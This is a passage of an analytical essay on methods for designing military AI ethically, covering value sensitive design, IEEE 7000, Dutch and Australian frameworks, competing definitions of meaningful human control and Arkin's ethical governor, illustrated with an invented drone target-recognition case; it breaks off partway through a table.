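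Dainow and Brey divide any AI project into six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting data, detailed development, and testing. The recognition aid's threshold would belong to the second phase, along with a plan naming who is responsible for each ethical task. During high-level design, the engineers would add a log of every label and a way for the operator to see the reasons for a label and overrule it.

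The data phase is directly relevant to the problem in the valley. Dainow and Brey tell developers to assume that all data are biased or incomplete until shown otherwise. They give the example of face recognition systems that work poorly on darker-skinned people because developers tested them only on white faces. A similarly flawed dataset for the drone would contain many air-defence vehicles parked in the open on exercise grounds, but hardly any of the cranes, fire engines and grain lorries that resemble them. In the final phase, the team tests whether users understand the output and its limits, and treats an ethical failure as seriously as a software bug, so a system that works but fails its ethical requirements is considered unfinished.

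In the first phase, Dainow and Brey rule out objectives that are likely to result in physical harm to people, and they add that a project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles should not proceed. A target-recognition aid would fail this check, because it exists to help an air force destroy vehicles and, usually, kill the people in them. The exclusion makes sense because the guidance is for Horizon Europe, which funds civilian research. But a military developer who adopts the method has to remove or rewrite this check, which is where the method most clearly leads to a refusal. The obvious replacement is to ask whether the weapon's purpose is lawful, but that is a much easier test to pass, and the rest of the method only helps the developer build the weapon more carefully.

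IEEE 7000, an engineering standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, leaves the choice of values more open. A team that follows the standard works through five processes. First, the team describes how people will use the system and in what setting. Second, it elicits and ranks stakeholders' values, considering the system's consequences, its effects on people's character and the duties involved. Third, it derives "ethical value requirements" and more technical system requirements from the ranked values. Fourth, it assesses the risk of not meeting each requirement and chooses design measures to reduce that risk. The fifth process, transparency management, runs throughout so that an outsider can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

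IEEE 7000 standardizes the process, not the result. Two companies could both follow it and still set the drone's threshold differently, one at 80% and the other at 99%, as long as each could document how it chose that figure. A critic could at least use the records to see where the companies' decisions differed.

### When values conflict

The threshold is difficult to choose because aircrew are at risk as well as civilians. If the aid displays "unknown" for a real air-defence vehicle, the vehicle may survive and shoot down an aircraft. Suppose that raising the threshold from 95% to 99% cuts the number of mislabelled trucks in the valley from 20 to 4, but also cuts the number of air-defence vehicles labelled from 9 to 6. The engineers must then decide whether avoiding 16 false labels justifies missing three more vehicles that threaten the aircrew.

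One approach is to put both kinds of error on a single scale. If the air force considers a missed air-defence vehicle five times as bad as a mislabelled truck, the stricter setting is slightly better, but at six times as bad, the looser setting is better. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to imagine anyone justifying the choice of six over five to the relatives of a dead pilot or lorry driver.

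The engineers could avoid the exchange rate by setting a minimum standard for each value. They might require the system to identify at least 8 of the 10 air-defence vehicles and mislabel no more than 10 trucks. Neither of the system's settings meets both requirements, so the team must relax one of them and still has to choose between protecting the aircrew and protecting the civilians.

The team might instead look for a design that eases the conflict. Dignum hopes that value sensitive design can combine conflicting values in a "win-win situation", and sometimes it can. A second sensor that picks up radar emissions might reduce both kinds of error, at least while the truck has its radar switched on. A second pass by the drone might do the same, although it takes time and could alert the enemy. The team could also reconsider whether the aircrew's safety requires destroying every air-defence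 vehicle in the valley, or perhaps just a safe route. These are the most attractive options, and a good reason to argue about the conflict before the design is fixed. But a better sensor may not exist, and the engineers will still have to set a threshold for the best one they can find.

Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, recommends a more formal procedure called an "ethical matrix", a table with stakeholders in the rows and values in the columns. Each cell contains what that group needs for that value. He used one to design a music recommender, where usefulness to listeners conflicted with diversity and fairness to little-known artists. The solution was to recommend songs moderately different from a listener's usual taste. Listeners who disliked the result could say so, and the system would then stay closer to what they usually liked. A matrix for the drone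 would show the conflict just as clearly, but the lorry driver has no similar way to correct the system.

Of the 17 projects that Winkler and Spiekermann examined in detail, seven acknowledged that values might conflict, and only one offered a structured, reproducible way of dealing with such conflicts, the "value dams and flows" method. Designers drop a feature if even a small group strongly objects to it (a dam) and favour features that many people like (a flow). The method suits office software, which it was created for. In the valley, if the villagers took part, some group would strongly object to almost any setting. If they didn't, designers would be settling the conflict by leaving out one side.

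No design procedure can resolve the moral disagreement behind these choices. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state may put the lives of its own soldiers ahead of those of civilians who are not under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that an army should take as much care around the other side's civilians as it would around its own. Dignum notes that cultures share many values but rank them differently, and that different rankings lead to different decisions by a machine. An engineer who sets the threshold takes a position in this dispute, perhaps without knowing it. The method can make this choice explicit and refer it to someone with the authority to make it.

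### The Dutch life-cycle method

Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, have tried to adapt these ideas to armed forces in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. They criticise existing approaches for concentrating on the design phase, because the system, the war and people's values will keep changing afterwards.

The method has four nested loops. In the governance loop, the slowest, lawmakers and military authorities set rules, such as a ban on using a system in towns. In the design loop, a mixed group divides tasks between the humans and the AI and writes requirements. In the development loop, engineers build and check the system and train its users. In the operation loop, commanders decide whether to deploy the system, configure it for the mission and review what happens. Each loop constrains the faster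 ones inside it and receives feedback from them.

Heijnen and colleagues mention autonomous weapons for a ship's self-defence as a case in which AI is needed because there is so little time. Direct human intervention may then be limited or impossible, so most of the control has to come from earlier decisions. They work through a different case, in which suicide attackers have been driving car bombs at the gate of a military base in a city. The base installs RivalReveal, an imaginary system of remotely activated rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a guard gives the order, the guns fire automatically within a zone the base has defined in advance. The guard may misidentify a car, and bystanders may be in the zone.

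The method starts with a weapons review, which leads to requirements for the guard's interface and for what the guns do when something fails. The developers also prepare training. Once the guns are in use, the armed forces monitor incidents and practical experience, and use what they learn to retrain guards, change the design or even revise the ethical guidelines.

The TNO team makes two observations that would improve the drone project. It insists that developers must not make moral choices that belong in the design loop. A programmer who sets the threshold at 95% because that is the software library's default has made such a choice. The team also identifies a neglected stage between development and use, when soldiers configure a system for a particular mission. At this stage somebody has to draw the firing zone for the guns, and somebody may be able to lower the drone's threshold the night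 before an attack, undoing months of careful work. Heijnen and colleagues admit that methods for controlling this stage are lacking.

The worked case leaves out the hardest requirements. It gives no figure for how certain the guard must be or how many bystanders may be in the zone, and it does not specify how the designers should weigh bystanders against the people inside the base. The feedback meant to improve the system will consist partly of reports about people it has shot. Such feedback is better than none, but it is a poor substitute for a sound requirement at the start. The method also depends on cooperation and openness among the participants, which the TNO team concedes are rare in practice. The team has yet to work out how to involve people who live where a mission takes place.

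### Australia's Method for Ethical AI in Defence

The Australian approach began with a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019. It brought together 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, industry, universities and civil society. They sat at tables devoted to different uses of AI, from combat to personnel management. They used an online platform to post claims about what should be allowed or forbidden, vote on each other's claims, and add evidence for or against them. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) turned the results into *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which does not represent an official position of the Australian defence department.

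The Method has five "facets", each with a question: responsibility (who is responsible for the AI?), governance (how do people control it?), trust, law and traceability. The facets cover 20 topics, such as education, human factors, misuse and protected symbols. The Method also gives project teams three tools. A checklist covers the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators, the ethical frameworks in use, expert advice and technical testing. A risk matrix lists an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each ethical issue. For larger projects whose ethical risk is above a threshold, the contractor also writes a legal and ethical assurance plan, which can be used in the weapons review.

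Assigning a name and a date to every problem is sensible project management, and it makes neglect easier to prove. But the matrix's instructions require the team to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of leaving an issue unaddressed. The most serious risk from the recognition aid is to lorry drivers, and a project can meet all its objectives even if they still face that risk.

Devitt and colleagues come closest to a testable requirement when they discuss protected symbols. They describe "MinAI", a proposal for weapons that recognise a few things they must never hit and would turn away if they detected a red cross, for example. It is a more modest version of the ethical governor, which would check an attack against a much wider set of rules. The argument for MinAI is that people make mistakes. In 2015, attackers struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that they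 had failed to recognise, even though it was on a no-strike list.

The engineers could test symbol recognition far more easily than "real doubt". But the enemy can paint a red cross on an air-defence truck. This is a war crime if it leads to deaths, but Devitt and colleagues expect such deception and want designers to plan for it. If the weapon always avoids the symbol, the truck remains a threat to aircrew. If the operator can override the weapon, the hospital's safety again depends on the human judgement that failed in 2015.

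*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) reports the first formal application of the Method, to an imagined command-and-control system modelled on a research system that Australia had developed with the United States, Britain and Canada. In a 2018 exercise, the research system let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people. It also had a module that led the operator through nine steps, based on the law of war, before releasing a weapon.

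The analysis took one person about three months of full-time work and raised some good questions. The imagined system would monitor the operator's stress and hide less urgent information when the workload became too heavy. One question was whether the operator could fairly be held responsible if a hidden item later turned out to be vital. The system would also offer a fixed menu of "plays", such as searching an area, so an operator might see a better option and have no way to choose it. Another module would check plans against several policies at once and negotiate between them when they clashed. Gaetjens and colleagues left open whether operators would know about the negotiation and whether a human should be able to overrule its result. Those two questions would be decisive if protecting civilians conflicted with keeping aircrew safe.

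They also advised developers that a less efficient algorithm may be better than the fastest or most accurate one if it is closer to how people ought to make the decision. The accounts of DARPA's advisers lacked this kind of advice. But the advice was for an imagined system, and a slower algorithm is harder to accept in one with a delivery date.

The study is a fairly weak test of the Method. Devitt helped write both the Method and the case study. The team used parts of the checklist but not the risk matrix or the assurance plan. They found that the three tools needed clearer definitions, more detailed instructions and a better connection to the 20 topics. The study supports the modest claim that a structured review can reveal problems early. It did not produce a requirement that the system could fail to meet, and there was no product to change.

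One of its recommendations does have a counterpart in later policy. Gaetjens and colleagues called for a framework to settle who answers for decisions that people make with AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an identifiable "Accountable Officer" at every stage of a system's life, and a written record whenever this responsibility passes to someone else. The case study may have contributed to these requirements, but the policy does not mention the Method or its three tools.

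### Evidence that the method changes products

Civilian projects provide more evidence, though less than one would expect after so many years. Winkler and Spiekermann searched for work on value sensitive design published between 1996 and 2016 and were able to read 219 papers. Nearly half included none of the three investigations, and many of the others only analysed values. Just 17 described a technology that its developers had built using the full method.

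All 17 projects came up with technical measures to support the values they had identified, so the method evidently leads to features. But only four reported going back and forth between the investigations, and only three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Eleven relied largely on features already known from existing technology. It is hard to tell how many of these features a competent team would have included anyway, because the review covers how developers used the method, not whether their products turned out better than others. Winkler and Spiekermann themselves call for best practices whose long-term effects have been evaluated.

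In 2006, M. L. Cummings published one of the 17 projects, a supervisory interface for command and control. People were therefore applying the approach to this kind of system long before the current wave of AI. The project was also one of the 13 with no reported iteration.

The evidence is even thinner for weapons. Heijnen and colleagues are only now testing their methods on realistic cases, and the Australian study examined a system that nobody had built. Neither compares a weapon developed with the method to one developed without it. The closest attempt seems to be the comparison that DARPA planned and then abandoned. A trial could be useful without involving a real weapon. Two teams could build the same recognition aid from the same data, with only one using ethics by design, and outsiders could compare the results.

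## What meaningful human control requires

Like "protect civilians", "human control" needs a more specific definition before engineers can build it into a weapon. Campaigners, philosophers, engineers and diplomats have all proposed definitions, but these differ so much that a weapon can meet one and fail another. A company's promise of meaningful human control therefore means little unless the company says which definition it is using.

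### Control over individual attacks

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But its military doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and treated this as legal as long as the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that a human sets some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing unless the government defines the phrase.

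The group called instead for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with at least three components. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why the system has suggested a particular object. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

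The words "over individual attacks" matter because if one order could cover every vehicle in a province for a month, a commander could make the legal judgements once and never think about any particular vehicle. An attack can include several targets, but Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would stretch the notion of an attack this far. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* notes that others soon dropped the qualification. It was then unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, some of its functions or each attack.

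In its 2016 paper, Article 36 also set out four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. It added that, in equally complex environments, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and therefore less under control.

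No one has settled how much control is enough. Article 36, a campaign group, accepts this and says the word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define what they require. That is reasonable for a group trying to start a negotiation, but it doesn't give engineers a specification to design to.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory, and deliberately wrote it as a set of design requirements. They started from the philosophy of free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to do it, so the mechanism does not respond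 to the reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "mechanism" to include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a human and the final effect.
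- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks their presence if two things are true: it would report children if they were there, and it would not report them if they weren't. A system can have a good record without meeting these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did it by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.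 The recognition aid for the valley could score just as well by learning what an exercise ground looks like, without tracking air-defence vehicles.

A weapon has to respond to human reasons as well as to facts. If the commander no longer wanted the attack, perhaps because friendly troops had entered the area, the weapon would have to behave differently.

Tracing is demanding because the same person must satisfy both (a) and (b). A weapon can fail this condition even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers may know exactly how often the software fails but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander may accept full responsibility but, after too little training, think the software is much better than it is. An army can't fix this by ordering commanders to take responsibility, because an order doesn't give them an understanding of the software.

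The theory does not define which reasons are "relevant". Tracking does not specify whose reasons count, so they might be those of a designer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. This makes some sense, since she is clearly to blame for the result, but it means an army can't offer control as proof that a weapon is lawful. If the relevant reasons are instead the ones she ought to have, the engineers must first settle moral disputes such as how much risk aircrew should accept to spare lorry drivers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a system satisfies the condition.

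### Turning the conditions into a design

"Respond to the relevant moral reasons" is still a long way from a line in a specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to bridge the distance with four properties. Their own examples are automated cars and hiring software, but it is easy enough to apply the properties to the valley:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which describes the situations in which it can work and those in which it ought to, and it stays inside them. A geofence that keeps a munition away from the village would be part of this.
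- Humans and AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. An operator who reads "unknown" as "harmless", when the software only means "below the threshold", does not.
- The relevant humans have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to what humans decided. Looking forward, people who make morally significant decisions know that they are responsible for them. Looking back, an investigator can readily find the decisions that led to an outcome.

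The third property comes with an ordering that designers can use: ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. An operator with a working "reject" button has authority, but if the screen shows too little for anyone to recognise a mistake, the operator lacks the ability and the design violates the ordering.

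The first property is harder to check. Software can enforce a geographical boundary, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundaries will remain blurred and that checking them requires deliberation rather than a yes-or-no test. They also want humans to be free to conclude that a certain use of AI is unacceptable, so the method can in principle lead to rejecting that use.

*Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) combines two levels of control. The operational level covers military planning before a mission and decisions during it. At the design level, Umbrello proposes a modified form of value sensitive design to achieve tracking and tracing. Designers would separate the values a system must respect from those it should promote, and would keep monitoring the system after deployment, because a system that learns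 can lose values built into it. Umbrello argues that "full" autonomy becomes unproblematic when both levels are in place.

This is nearly the opposite of what the inventors of the term wanted. Article 36 (2015) told diplomats that it certainly did not see meaningful human control as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. Umbrello is right that a weapon nobody steers at the last moment may still be the product of many careful human decisions, but those decisions offer little reassurance if none of them concerned the specific target it hits.

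Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), who work at TNO like the team behind the life-cycle method, offer a simpler definition in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. Humans make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values. A machine may still carry out a decision that humans have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship chosen by the crew that fired it. It is less clear whether a mine that waits for a certain acoustic signature is only carrying out a human decision, and less clear still for an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that they can't draw a sharp line, and leave it to experts to judge whether the machine has any freedom in interpreting its orders.

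They also distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control allows more time to think, but realtime control can use more accurate information, so a good design normally includes both. For example, a commander might decide in advance that a surveillance drone must not fly low over civilians, and an operator might take over if the drone meets a situation the rule doesn't cover.

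The designers analyse the technology and the military context to find out where such arrangements are necessary. They then take soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians through scenarios, including ones in which things go wrong. A human must decide wherever two values conflict. The team can respond by restricting the system to certain settings, dividing the work differently between people and machines, or giving the machine a moral model. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider the technology for moral models immature. They also acknowledge that some systems may have no acceptable setting, which amounts to a ban.

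They propose three measures for evaluation: whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they afterwards consider the team's decisions ethically appropriate. As a first step, they had eight Dutch soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual town where a block of flats had exploded. Each imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some participants wanted control, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and found it hard to be sure that a robot in front of them was not hostile.

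In response, the designers added requirements to limit communication and to show where each robot was and what it was doing. This is decent evidence that such methods reveal problems early (Claim 1). But the trial was small and exploratory, had no comparison design, and recorded what the soldiers said about control without testing whether they would have caught a robot's mistake.

### The official wordings

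Governments have mostly avoided the term "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, instead requires a design that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. This requirement is permissive. A commander can exercise judgment by studying a map and launching a munition that nobody can then recall. The appropriate level can also fall as combat speeds up. And unless other rules require more, a system that allows people to exercise judgment meets the requirement even if they are too busy to do so.

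In Geneva, the expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "control" should matter because judgement can end at launch, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what happens. But "context-appropriate" lets a government argue that a given context calls for very little of either. Britain has used "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. That wording is weaker, since even an officer who presses a button without looking is involved.

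States were still debating the meaning of the Geneva phrase in September 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair later moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move might suggest an additional duty, but Türkiye rejected that reading when the group finished in September 2026. Its delegate said, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had also sought flexibility on human judgment.

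The diplomats' deletions matter more than the argument over adjectives. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for compliance with the law, but omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. Those four properties are the ones an engineer could most easily turn into requirements. Without them, a government can endorse human control while telling its suppliers almost nothing about how to provide it.

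### A gun, a munition and a list

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular weapons. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales, can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that crews use this mode only in open waters, against fast, clearly identifiable targets, and where falling debris does less harm. In that setting, almost anything small and fast that heads straight for the ship is a missile, so although the gun responds only to speed and direction, it tracks the captain's reason for firing quite well. The captain can understand the gun and knows who ordered its use, which satisfies tracing. There is little time for realtime control, but prior control is strong.

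The gun therefore meets most of the definitions, including both official wordings. It is doubtful whether it meets Article 36's strictest formula, which calls for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack" (on Article 36's website). The crew can satisfy that formula only if switching on the gun against an expected salvo counts as a single attack. These conclusions apply only in open water. If the ship enters a busy harbour with the gun still in automatic mode, fast objects may not be missiles and debris may land on people. The gun could then be outside meaningful human control, even though its software has not changed.

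A munition that loiters over the valley has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose its software mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for air-defence vehicles, as the recognition aid did, and the munition dives on the first match. If it circles above a road for ten minutes and sees five trucks, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If it searches the whole valley for six hours and sees 200 trucks, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. (This assumes that the errors are independent and that no real air-defence vehicle turns up first.) Article 36's rule about area and duration therefore matters in practice, because a longer search over a wider area can greatly increase the risk of hitting a civilian even when the munition's accuracy stays the same.

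The connection to the commander's reasons also weakens over time. If a ceasefire begins in the third hour and the munition has no data link, it will attack anyway, so it fails to track the reason that now matters most. Tracing may still succeed, because an operator could understand this and accept the blame. The American wording would probably allow the launch if a commander had weighed the risks. Under the Geneva wording, a government would have to explain what control remained after launch, though it could answer that it had limited the area in advance.

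Designers can make the weapon safer by shortening its flight time or by adding a geofence or a link that sends a picture to a person and waits for approval. The link helps only if that person can judge what the picture shows.

This is the difficulty with the third case, in which an officer spends a few seconds approving each target on a list produced by software. Article 36 began its 2016 paper from the premise that someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without clear awareness, is not really in control. By that standard the officer may lack control, even though this case appears to offer the most control of the three because a human must act before every attack. The officer and software together can also fail the tracking test. If the officer would approve an attack on a building even if it were a school and not a weapons store, the system does not respond to the most important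 fact about the building.

Tracing may fail too, because the programmers know the error rate while the officer, who does not, carries the responsibility. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the officer's position, in which people take the blame for a system they were never able to control.

A few seconds can be enough for the final approval if analysts have spent hours on each building and the officer only confirms that nothing has changed. Most of the control then lies in the analysts' earlier work. A quick approval is a bad sign only when nobody did that work, or when the officer can't tell whether anybody did.

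Yet the Geneva wording probably does not cover the list. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, the states agreed to characterise autonomous weapons as those that can detect, select and strike a target without human intervention. Even an officer's hasty approval seems to count as intervention. The general law of war still applies to the attack, but the specific wording on control seems to leave out the case in which control may be weakest.

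### Can human and machine agency be separated?

All of these definitions seem to assume that the human and the machine are separate, and that the human can control the machine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Jutta Weber have argued that autonomy does not belong to either the human or the machine separately. Weber and Jens Hälterlein have turned this argument into an objection to meaningful human control itself.

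Hälterlein and Weber begin their argument with how people use complex systems. What an operator notices and can do depends on the software, the training data, the interface and the surrounding procedures. Users adapt to the machine, and a machine that learns may adapt to its users. Agency therefore arises from the whole "assemblage" of people and machines. For example, if an engineer sets the threshold for which vehicles appear on the screen as probable targets, the operator's judgement starts from that selection. No independent human judgement is then left to correct the machine. Hälterlein and Weber conclude that real control over AI-assisted targeting does not seem feasible, even for an army willing to give up speed. They admit that they have not solved the problem of how anyone could then be responsible.

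This is a serious problem for the idea that control means having a person in the loop. It is also awkward for van Diggelen and colleagues, whose definition prohibits any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Yet they approve of software that proposes courses of action and estimates civilian harm, which would be pointless if it had no influence.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a better reply, because their theory doesn't require the separation. They treat the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and apply tracking to operators, interfaces and software together. Tracking requires this whole mechanism to respond to human reasons, which it can do even if nobody can say where the operator's contribution stops. Similarly, we don't usually think a blind person's cane controls their walk, even though it shapes what they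 know about the pavement.

Tracing requires somebody to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, but the operator doesn't have to understand every connection in a neural network. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what they know about an aircraft, and are still responsible for flying it. A commander might know enough if reliable tests showed how often the software fails in stated conditions and the mission stayed within those conditions.

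The reply does not fully answer the objection. A system could shape an operator's reasons and then respond to them faithfully. If the screen makes a farmer look like a fighter, the operator will want to attack and the weapon will carry out that wish, which the machine helped to produce. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that the system has failed to track the facts, since the farmer is not a fighter. That works for a factual error, but less well when the software has gradually changed what an operator considers suspicious or how much civilian harm seems normal. Hälterlein and Weber are right to worry about this, but it is a reason to examine particular systems and does not show that control is impossible in all of them.

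### What a test could measure

Researchers could test tracking fairly directly. They could prepare pairs of scenarios that differ in one morally relevant fact, such as whether a vehicle is an air-defence truck or a fire engine, or whether the commander has withdrawn the order. They would run each pair through the whole system, including operators working at a realistic pace, and count how often the outcome changes as it should. Other pairs would differ only in something irrelevant, such as snow on the ground, and the outcome should stay the same. Testing only the software would miss cases in which it displays a correct warning but the operator has no time to read it.

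A version of this experiment could also test the objection about separability. One group of operators would see the software's selection, while another would get the raw images and plenty of time. If the two groups reached very different judgements about the same vehicles, the system would be shaping the first group's reasons and not just informing them. The second group could also make mistakes, so the researchers would still need to know what the vehicles were.

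Parts of tracing can also be measured. Commanders could predict how often a weapon will fail in given conditions, and testers could compare those predictions with the results. Investigators could try to identify from the logs of a simulated accident who chose the threshold, who drew the search area and who approved the attack. Other quantities are simple enough to write into a contract: the maximum area and flight time, the number of attacks one activation may cover, the delay before a recall order takes effect, and the time an operator has for each decision. Automation bias is one reason to measure which errors operators catch as well as how long they have to decide.

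The feeling of control is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but on its own it is the least useful of van Diggelen and colleagues' three measures. An easy-to-use interface may make people feel in control of a system whose errors they never notice. Asking a team afterwards whether its decisions were ethical has a similar weakness, because the team may not know whom it hit, and the people it hit are not asked.

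Some parts of the definitions cannot be measured. An examiner can check that a commander has signed a statement accepting responsibility and understands it, but not whether she would feel responsible for a mistaken attack. No experiment can determine whose moral reasons a weapon ought to track. If operators stopped 80 of 100 wrong attacks in a trial, researchers could report that figure confidently, but none of the definitions sets the number that would be enough.

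## Programming the laws of war into the weapon, and testing the result

An operator with ten seconds to approve an attack may miss the software's mistake even with a good screen. Some designers have therefore tried to program the weapon so that it cannot fire unless the attack satisfies certain rules.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to program the laws of war into a weapon in the late 2000s, with US Army funding. He named his system the ethical governor, after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. Researchers generally consider it the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

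### From sensors to permission

The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It does not search for targets or fly the aircraft. When the software proposes an attack, the governor either lets the command through or replaces it with a harmless one, such as continuing the patrol.

The first input comes from recognition software, which assigns each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. Commanders set the minimum certainty before the mission. The governor combines this information with maps, orders and outside intelligence to produce simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".

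It then compares these statements with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single one is enough to block an attack. Obligations come from the orders for the mission, such as "engage enemy convoys", and at least one of them has to apply. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on this second condition because they don't think legal permission alone is enough reason for a robot to kill.

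An attack that satisfies both sets of rules goes to a proportionality check. Each target has a "military necessity" from 1 to 5, and a table sets the collateral damage allowed at each level: none at level 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The software starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would cause the least harm. If the harm still exceeds the limit, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack. In symbols:

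permission = I ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ P

Here I means that the identification is certain enough, each F means that a particular prohibition applies, each O means that a particular obligation applies, and P means that the software has found a weapon and release point within the limit.

The software checks weapons in a set order and stops at the first acceptable one, so it may choose a bomb that kills two villagers when a smaller missile would have destroyed the target and harmed nobody. That is hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution. The table and the weapon data were hypothetical, and a programmer could easily change the order. But whoever set the order also made a legal decision, in code that a lawyer might never read.

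A human can override the governor in either direction. One operator alone can immediately cancel permission to fire. Firing when the governor has forbidden it requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and a superior. The system first shows them each rule they are about to break, and it reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only by holding its fire.

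The design combines the governor's output with the operator's using an "exclusive or", so an active override inverts whatever the governor's output is. Taken literally, this is a risky way to build an emergency stop. Suppose an operator uses the override to halt an attack, and a second later the governor also withdraws permission because the target has driven up to a hospital. The override would then turn the governor's refusal into permission. The two-person rule should catch this, but a stop button that always stops the attack would be safer.

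Before the mission, a "responsibility advisor" shows the operator each obligation, along with any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator acknowledges them one by one and types their name to accept responsibility. Investigators can then identify who accepted responsibility, but not necessarily whether that person understood the rules. Arkin and colleagues tried the advisor with an experimenter playing a new user, and it displayed the right rules for two missions. They had not yet found out whether advised users would obey the law more often than others.

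### One strike through the governor

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, a drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery and the governor blocked the attack. In another, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed a 500-pound bomb at a point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The simulator supplied the facts, so these runs tested the governor's logic but not a drone's ability to discover them.

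The valley gives a better idea of how much the governor needs to know. Suppose an armed drone patrols it alone and finds the air-defence truck near the village (the figures are invented):

| Check | Input in this strike | What must already be right |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | "Air-defence vehicle", 97% certain; minimum 95% | The label, and a certainty score that holds in this valley |
| Area | Inside the kill zone | The drone's position, and the zone the staff drew |
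| Prohibitions | No clinic or shrine nearby, no sign of surrender | An up-to-date map, and a correct reading of what the crew is doing |
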